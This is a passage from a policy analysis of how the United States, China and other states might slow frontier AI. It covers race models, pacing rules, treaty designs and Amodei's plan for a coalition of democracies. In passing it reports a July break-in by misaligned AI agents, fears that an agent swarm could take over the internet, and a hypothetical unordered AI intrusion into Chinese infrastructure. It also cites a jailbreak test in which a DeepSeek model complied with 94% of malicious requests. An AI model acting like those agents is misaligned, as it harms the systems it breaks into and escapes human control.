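Under the second assumption, the leader's pause achieves little by itself because the follower goes through its own takeoff while learning about safety half as fast as the leader. But if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety advances, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk to 47%. With the same sharing but no pause, the risk is 94%. A country that slows down alone would therefore want its rival to have its safety research, unless it expects to be able to shut down the rival's program.

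### Why some domestic rules raise global risk

A government can slow its developers without stopping them. Gan compares several rules, with these results when the follower races:

| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Of which from the follower | Danger lasts until each finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
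| Only older models may help with research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| At least 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety, the rest for customers | 41% | 31 points | 86% |

The ceiling and the restriction to older models lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively, but those figures leave out the risk from the follower. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, so the leader spends longer at high capability while the follower, which has no such rule, catches up and becomes just as dangerous. Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole period, and the extra safety research also helps.

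This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's argument in August that most of the slowdown should come late, when each month is more dangerous and smarter AI can help with the safety work, though the group acknowledged that weak protection against theft might favor slowing down earlier. By the end of November, in another post, the group had turned against rules that let development continue until auditors find a model too dangerous. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this approach to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. This reason for slowing down early differs from Gan's.

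The dispute matters for two legislative proposals in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One would block models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which resembles Gan's ceiling. The other would impose a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors, which resembles the restriction to older models. But Gan's warning about the ceiling and the restriction depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger. In the table's last column, the ceiling does no harm and the restriction helps slightly.

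### What could shorten the time

A government planning a pause would have to know the size of its lead, and China's lag on Epoch AI's index has ranged from four to 14 months. If the follower's own research and the diffusion rate were the same as in the 12-month example, the follower would take about 10 months to close a gap of four months of progress and about 17 months to close a gap of 14. Catch-up time varies less than the lead because a wider gap also speeds up diffusion. Even so, a country that paused for 12 months when its rival needed only 10 to catch up would spend the last two months behind.

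A larger uncertainty is how much the follower depends on the leader. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation helps Chinese developers but denies that it is the main source of their progress. If so, they would slow down less after an American halt. Gan's model gives these catch-up times for a follower that is six months behind and has been keeping pace:

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time |
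|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |

With no diffusion, Amodei's rule is exactly right. A follower that also had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

Diffusion covers more than distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds that a follower can wait and buy the same training data and practice tasks for less. It estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if China could not follow the United States. If so, Chinese developers could reach a frozen American frontier on their own in a little over a year, and sooner if they kept learning from models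 already released. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year. But ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the Institute for Progress's estimate of how much distillation helps China, and Beren thinks people exaggerate that effect.

Making diffusion harder would lengthen catch-up time, whereas discovering that diffusion was never important would shorten the estimate. If the United States could halve the rate of diffusion and the follower's own research stayed the same, catch-up time in Gan's model would rise from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader used all the extra time to pause, the global risk would fall from 29% to 18%. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that its new safeguards cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99%, although the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning also leaves the code it writes and many of its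 actions visible, and Chinese developers can train on those.

Theft is harder to fit into the formula, which assumes gradual diffusion, because a spy who copies the leader's best model could close the gap in a day. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that AI companies are vulnerable to cyber intrusions and insiders. This risk weakens the case for relying on a 12-month lead, but also the case for racing. The AI Futures Project thinks that China could get superhuman AI right after American companies build it, because those companies cannot yet keep out a determined state. If they improved their security while they slowed down, the United States could end up with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

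AI that speeds up research makes all of these estimates less certain. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that fully automated AI research is approaching, but that it is less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities. In Gan's model, doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months raises the risk that remains after the leader's best solitary pause from 29% to 49%. The model also makes each country's research speed depend on its own AI. A follower that could use the leader's stolen models as researchers would speed up its own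 research, and the leader would then have to move faster to stay ahead.

Gan also treats the growth of compute as fixed. But a long pause could discourage investors from funding new data centers, and a leader that stopped building them would restart with less of the advantage that lets it widen its lead in Gan's model.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided a small real example on November 30, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. WSOC-TV reports that the delay runs from November to January and that no particular incident prompted it. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over China is rarely more than six to 12 months. The rival that matters most to a company slowing down alone is therefore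 another American company.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay. This is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

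Restricting how new models contribute to research would have more effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it did this throughout takeoff, Lifland expects full automation of AI research to come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland is very uncertain about the estimates for the longer wait, which generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

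Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, even if China takes twice as long to catch up as the lead suggests. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, the time China needs to catch up would limit how long the talks could last.

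## Which states an agreement needs

The number of states an agreement needs depends on how long the slowdown has to last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The six-month figure, like Amodei's rule about the lead, assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down when American ones stopped.

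The group has to grow over longer periods, because training a model of a given capability takes fewer chips over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years and two in ten. Two governments might manage a delay of a year or two, but a delay of decades would need nearly every government, unless the members could also stop the research that makes training more efficient.

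### What each kind of state contributes

| What the state has | Examples | The danger if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | United States, with China some months behind | It advances the frontier or catches up with it |
| Makers of chips and chipmaking tools | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan | It supplies a new program elsewhere |
| Large data centers | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia | Developers from member states move their work there |
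| None of these | Most states | Small now, larger as training gets cheaper |

An agreement needs the frontier developers from the start. The chip suppliers control only new chips, so their membership can prevent a new program but does little to slow one that already has data centers.

States that host data centers are easy to overlook because they may have no leading AI company. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an AI campus with five gigawatts of power. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100 chip, counting servers and cooling, the campus could run roughly 3.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates imply about two million for all of China at the end of 2025. According to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025), the US commerce secretary stressed guarantees against the diversion of American technology. Such guarantees keep chips away from China, but they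 would not stop an American company from using the campus for work that a slowdown had banned at home.

### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. They doubt that anyone will learn to control such a system before somebody builds one, so their draft treaty would halt progress toward it, for decades if necessary.

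An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Other states with enough power or leverage over AI could gain seats later, but a small council can change the rules quickly. The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP:

- Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
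- Training below 10²² FLOP needs neither.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore run experiments but would struggle to complete a forbidden training run.

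The treaty's upper limit is strict enough that it would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit about 15 months later. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed by as much as years of ordinary progress would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of seven.

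For this reason the draft bans research that would make general AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

States outside the agreement could not get AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, the parties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means. A note to the draft compares the danger of an outsider's superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Scher and colleagues expect few states to test this, because the United States and China together could offer security and access to AI infrastructure, or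 impose sanctions.

Most states would probably join an agreement to slow frontier AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. That record, which many people would call good for a treaty, would be a failure for the AI agreement, because its premise is that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. Threatening force against a nuclear-armed state outside the agreement could also start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent.

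### Plan A and its fallback

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a temporary slowdown in its main path, Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the scenario, in which a US president seeks a deal with China in 2028 or 2029. The two countries then let AI advance under a common ceiling, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI matches top human experts, and use those systems to study how to control stronger ones. They allow superintelligence in 2040, but would extend the pause if the control problem were still unsolved.

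Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies and inspects the other governments' companies, without a global regulator. The agreement would start with the United States and China and eventually include every state with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match it, so the plan could start with one state.

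It is less clear how much say the others would have. The report recommends a deal among "all major world powers," according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the other states as observers with almost no vote, which would follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. Alexander does not think their membership is strictly necessary, because in his view no other country can do much with AI. That underestimates the suppliers, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which would be giving up sales under an agreement they could not amend and would have good reason to ask for more than observer status.

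MIRI's draft and Plan A also differ on research. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress, but it would require developers to publish how they train their models so that outsiders could check for dangerous practices and hidden loyalties. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objected that publication speeds up the whole field, and proposed that American and Chinese researchers monitor each other's laboratories and keep the results secret. Another participant replied that either government could then secretly use any highly efficient method the researchers discovered. But if developers published such a method, every state with modest computers could use it. Plan A can therefore work with few member states only if advanced AI continues to require large data centers.

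The agreement could also collapse after both countries had spent years building more data centers. Kokotajlo warns that a renewed race could begin with ten or even 100 times as much compute as the parties had when they signed. He proposes that they destroy the new data centers if the deal fails. That promise would be hard to keep, because the government that destroyed its data centers first would be vulnerable to the other.

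Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A requires each government to acquire the other's strengths. American officials would need something like Beijing's command over industry, while the Chinese Communist Party would have to accept independent audits and limits on its discretion. The people who proposed the plan put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it did happen.

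Plan B is the fallback if China refuses. It combines measures to slow China down with the slow resumption that Lifland recommends if talks fail. No other state has to sign anything, though American restrictions on chips would still need help from suppliers and hosts. The risk is that Beijing would respond to these measures by racing harder.

### Middle powers and the universal route

Middle powers could try to slow frontier AI by withholding what its developers need. If the Netherlands stopped supplying chipmaking machines and Taiwan and South Korea stopped supplying chips, even American companies would soon struggle to expand. But the United States would keep its existing data centers and could retaliate. Taiwan relies on American military support, and ASML makes part of its machines' light sources in San Diego. A coalition that needs all three countries could also lose most of its power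 if Washington persuaded one of them to leave.

Some researchers want middle powers to pool their compute and talent in a joint frontier program. This would give them influence over how other countries develop AI and something to trade for a slowdown. But it would add a competitor, and Europe has only about one-eleventh as much compute as the United States. A more modest coalition could agree not to host training that the United States or China had restricted at home. This would achieve little unless at least one of them slowed down, but it would make that slowdown harder to evade.

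A treaty open to all states avoids the complaint that a few powers are making rules for everyone else. But it would bind only the states that ratified it, and its terms would have to suit governments with very different views of the danger. The United Nations has so far created forums for AI but has not set limits on it. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel with 40 members and a regular global dialogue on AI governance.

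UN Security Council resolutions can bind all UN members. In 2004 the Council required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If the other three permanent members accepted it, an agreement between the United States and China could be extended to every UN member without nearly 200 ratifications. But any of the five could veto enforcement against itself.

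China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. It has no obvious means of stopping a non-member's frontier work. If the United States stayed out, the members would have at most 28% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The organization could become a rival club for states that the United States had excluded from a club of its own.

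### A Chinese refusal and a host abroad

A government choosing among these designs would want to know what happens if China refuses to take part or if a third country hosts work the agreement restricts.

| Design | China refuses | A third country hosts restricted work |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | The council loses half its members, and China becomes a target of sanctions | The parties cut off chips, then escalate |
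| Plan A | Plan B replaces it | The host can get new chips only for inspected data centers |
| Plan B | The plan already assumes this | The United States has to find and stop the work itself |
| Middle-power coalition | Members keep their leverage over American developers but have little over China | Members can refuse to host, but outsiders can still offer |
| Universal treaty or UN resolution | China can decline to ratify or use its veto | The host must stop it if the treaty or resolution binds it |

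MIRI's proposed halt would suffer more if China refused to join than if any other country did. Its enforcement provisions are designed for two superpowers acting together against weaker outsiders. Without China, the parties would be trying to deny chips to a country that makes its own, while threatening a nuclear power. They would also have stopped their own research indefinitely while only months ahead of China.

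The AI Futures Project's strategy handles refusal better because it lets the United States resume development. But Lifland wants a pause during negotiations, and in the example based on Gan's model, six months of pausing would use up more than two-thirds of a six-month lead. The United States would then start Plan B with much less room to go slowly than it had when it paused. Negotiators could reduce this loss by setting a deadline, although China might then wait for it to pass.

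Middle powers have already used much of their leverage over China. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there, so a threat to withhold them would change nothing. An agreement that started with democracies could at least take effect if China refused to join, while a universal agreement could not.

The hosting problem arises even if China accepts. Stricter rules in member states could drive work abroad and would raise what developers would pay a country to host it. MIRI's draft is the most thorough response, because it covers clusters too small for most export controls and denies chips to any state outside the treaty. Plan A instead offers states monitored data centers on their own territory. That offer may be hard to make if American policy continues in its present direction. After his November trip to Asia, President Trump told reporters that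 he would not let American companies build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This would reduce the work American developers move abroad, but also remove one of the main rewards for joining Plan A.

The United States has already tried to stop one kind of leakage, in which Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they are barred from buying. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity did not itself fall under the export rules. A rule announced on November 15 is meant to prevent this evasion through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

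Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half speed, that many chips could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in just over two weeks, so a customer could stay below the American threshold and still break MIRI's proposed limit. A run 100 times larger, closer to the scale of frontier training, would take the same chips more than four years.

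The rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely places for diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but have to report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exemption makes sense for a policy against China, but a slowdown would have to end it, or an American developer could move restricted training to Malaysia. The Commerce Department can also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. This gives it leverage over host countries that haven't signed the agreement, but only as long as they need American chips or access to the American market.

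### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No agreement between the United States and China so far limits frontier AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." He accused China of wanting to stop American progress because it was behind, and put the American lead at one to two years. The average lead on Epoch AI's index is seven months.

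A channel could still prevent an accident from becoming a crisis. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese infrastructure without anyone ordering it to, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that this was not an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. MIRI's team would begin with modest measures of this kind to build confidence, so the channel is compatible with a later slowdown, though equally with a race in which both sides want to avoid misunderstandings.

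Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, days after the new American chip rule. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor this, and Bessent said it would not stop either country from seeking a technological advantage. A country could fully keep that commitment and still train ever more capable models.

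The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super." KJZZ notes that this was a departure for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China. But he gave no details. When NBC asked what minimal safeguards would involve, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

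In early December Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two are expected to discuss AI regulation, along with trade and Taiwan, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). An agreement on tariffs is more likely than one on AI, because parts of the two countries' trade truce expire on January 10.

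## The argument for starting with democracies

If China will not agree to slow down, the democracies could start without it. Amodei is the best-known advocate of this approach. He has argued for a coalition of democracies since 2024. At first he wanted it to move fast, and he did not propose that it also slow down until September 2026.

### From an entente to a slowdown

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that the adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to further competition.

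Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), describes two possible futures. In one, the US government closes the loopholes in its chip controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it leaves them open, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic warned that a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them, but it did not propose a slowdown.

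A month later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explained how the coalition would work. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, align their safety rules and defend one another. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. It resembles the climate club Nordhaus proposed, except that outsiders would lose access to chips instead of paying a tariff. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression, so the Chinese government could not qualify just by slowing its developers down.

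By September Amodei had concluded that the democracies needed to slow down too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. First, progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the July break-in by OpenAI's models had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave, and he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He had earlier treated the lead over China as something to gain and defend, but now he also wanted to give up some of it for safety.

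### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies, and global coordination. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad.

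Coordination among democracies means that their AI companies agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a promise by rival developers to improve their products more slowly could violate it. Amodei therefore wants the government to grant a waiver so that the companies can negotiate. A limit set by Congress would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a private agreement.

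Global coordination means the United States and other democracies seeking agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for these agreements. The talks would begin with a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they could go on to required testing before release and then to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The highest level is a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

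Amodei wrote that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order," and governments and companies have not taken them in order so far. In November he welcomed the incident hotline between Washington and Beijing, a small example of global coordination that came before the democracies had agreed on any limit. He also described the third step more narrowly, as coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. The democracies would therefore go first mainly by accepting limits before China did.

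At present, those limits would fall almost entirely on American companies, and the other democracies matter more as suppliers. The second step is therefore more like American domestic regulation, with foreign help on export controls, than a treaty among equals.

In September, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae objected that this lets others watch the company but does not slow it down. Anthropic has since added its six-week training delay and its 14-day waiting period for new models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, in which case the 14-day waits would add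 at most 84 days.

### The argument as five premises

Amodei does not set out his case as a formal argument, but it depends on five claims:

- An authoritarian lead in AI would be a grave danger.
- The democracies' lead is long enough that they can spend part of it on safety.
- Export controls can preserve that lead.
- A slowdown among democracies is easier to verify than one that includes China.
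- Coordinating first, while keeping their lead, would leave the democracies stronger when they negotiate with China.

If all of these are true, the democracies should slow down by less than their lead, keep restricting chips, and use their position to seek a wider agreement.

### The danger of an authoritarian lead

Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous whether or not Chinese developers could control their AI. If they couldn't, the world would face the risks that he says American companies are working to prevent. If they could, China would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In June he compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

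Anthropic's paper also warns of a danger to China's own citizens. Dictatorships have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that limit. The paper also gives evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. When a US government center tried a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

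Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in models means domination. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more of its factories and vehicles. A drone fleet requires minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units as well as AI. A lead in model rankings can also disappear with the next release. This view fits the strategy that Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* attributes to China, which is to accept being one or two years behind in models for about a decade and win by applying AI more widely.

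The best reply is that a lead of even a few months could matter for cyberattacks, which don't require factories. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile government that had such a model first could have used similar bugs to break into other countries' systems. The comparison with Marines and swordsmen depends on a gap of three years, several times the present one. A government also doesn't need a lead to repress its citizens, because it can watch them with last year's model.

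Bauschard's doubt also supports slowing down. If being a few months behind would rarely be decisive, the United States could accept a slowdown longer than its lead. Amodei's limit on the slowdown therefore depends on his claim about domination.

### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei thinks researchers can use extra time much better now than in 2023, when the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. But in November he put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. By his figures, the democracies could use up their whole lead and still get only the lower end of the time he hopes for. To get more, they would have to widen the lead, reach a deal with China, or count on China slowing down when it has less to copy.

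David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, objected that the lead over China is too short to give up by slowing down. In 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, he estimates the lead at six to nine months and concludes that "every month counts."

The AI Futures Project objects for the opposite reason, because it thinks getting risk that low would take many years of slowdown. In the group's reply to Amodei, Lifland notes that Amodei barely mentions international coordination, and infers that he expects a domestic slowdown to be enough. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the safety research. If Lifland is right, no plausible American lead is long enough, so the group would try to negotiate Plan A first. It still supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing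 and embedded evaluators.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had attacked the original entente strategy in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that it assumes the democracies will be able to control the AI they build. He called the contest a suicide race rather than an arms race because, if nobody knows how to control such a system, the side that builds it first loses along with everyone else. He wanted the United States and China each to impose binding safety standards at home, out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same.

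Tegmark's criticism applies more to the 2024 strategy than to the 2026 plan, because Amodei now wants to use the lead to slow down. But the new plan still depends on solving the control problem in the time available. Amodei says AI can be built safely and promises to stop if he concludes otherwise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong.

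Some researchers reply that measuring the lead in months understates it. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI improves, more compute increasingly means more AI systems running research experiments in parallel. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies split the US total equally, each would have only about 2.25 times as much as a pooled Chinese program.

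ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimate of the American lead, because American companies often hold back their best models for longer than Chinese ones do. It also concludes that pacing would shrink that lead but probably not eliminate it. This is a better reply to Sacks than to Lifland, since two extra months make little difference to a problem that takes many years.

Amodei and Lifland are partly talking about different goals. A year of safety work could greatly reduce the danger and still leave far more than either of them would accept, as the leader's 12-month pause does in Gan's model. The lead is long enough to make a slowdown worthwhile, but a slowdown of that length probably wouldn't reduce the danger enough.

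### What export controls can preserve

Amodei wants the democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. He backs three American bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic's paper cites an analysis estimating that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese labs also say the shortage of compute is one of their main constraints.

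The usual objection to the controls is that they encourage China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big chip programs years before the controls began. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they may still have strengthened it. Anthropic's better evidence is that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind despite the money spent on them.

Controls have preserved the lead in compute much better than the lead in models. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close through smuggling, rented chips and distillation. In one case, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if governments stop these practices, which is longer than the lead the United States has now.

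Some controls would also take effect too slowly. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, Saif Khan, a former US official, discusses a projection that stopping sales of chipmaking tools now could leave China producing about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. Amodei expects AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two if present trends continue. Tighter enforcement against smuggling and remote access could help in that time, but tool controls would bring most of their benefit later.

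The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if China slows down more than the United States does, but they conflict when American companies try to widen the lead by racing ahead.

Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. She thinks Americans overrate several Chinese advantages. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If people keep believing China is about to win despite such evidence, a larger lead will not reassure them.

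### Checking companies in democracies

Amodei's plan relies on evaluators to show that each company is keeping its promises. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can publish a critical report but can't fine the company or stop its training.

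The voluntary version already has problems. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for giving evaluators access but says neither has provided all it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that any developer could write its risk reports to satisfy the letter of a law. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make it hard to enforce a limit on how fast it advances.

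These objections show that verification among democracies is difficult, but they don't show that it is as difficult as in China. Congress could require companies to admit evaluators, and American courts could enforce the requirement. Employees who saw cheating could report it to a regulator or the press. Amodei now wants legislation to make embedded evaluators mandatory, and he says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages similar steps across the industry. This premise is probably the strongest of the five, although it compares a program that already has some outside access with one that has almost none.

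Finding a willing government is harder than finding a workable way to inspect. The New Indian Express reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he also opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins." If he keeps to that view, the United States will not impose the limits that the second step depends on.

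### Negotiating from ahead

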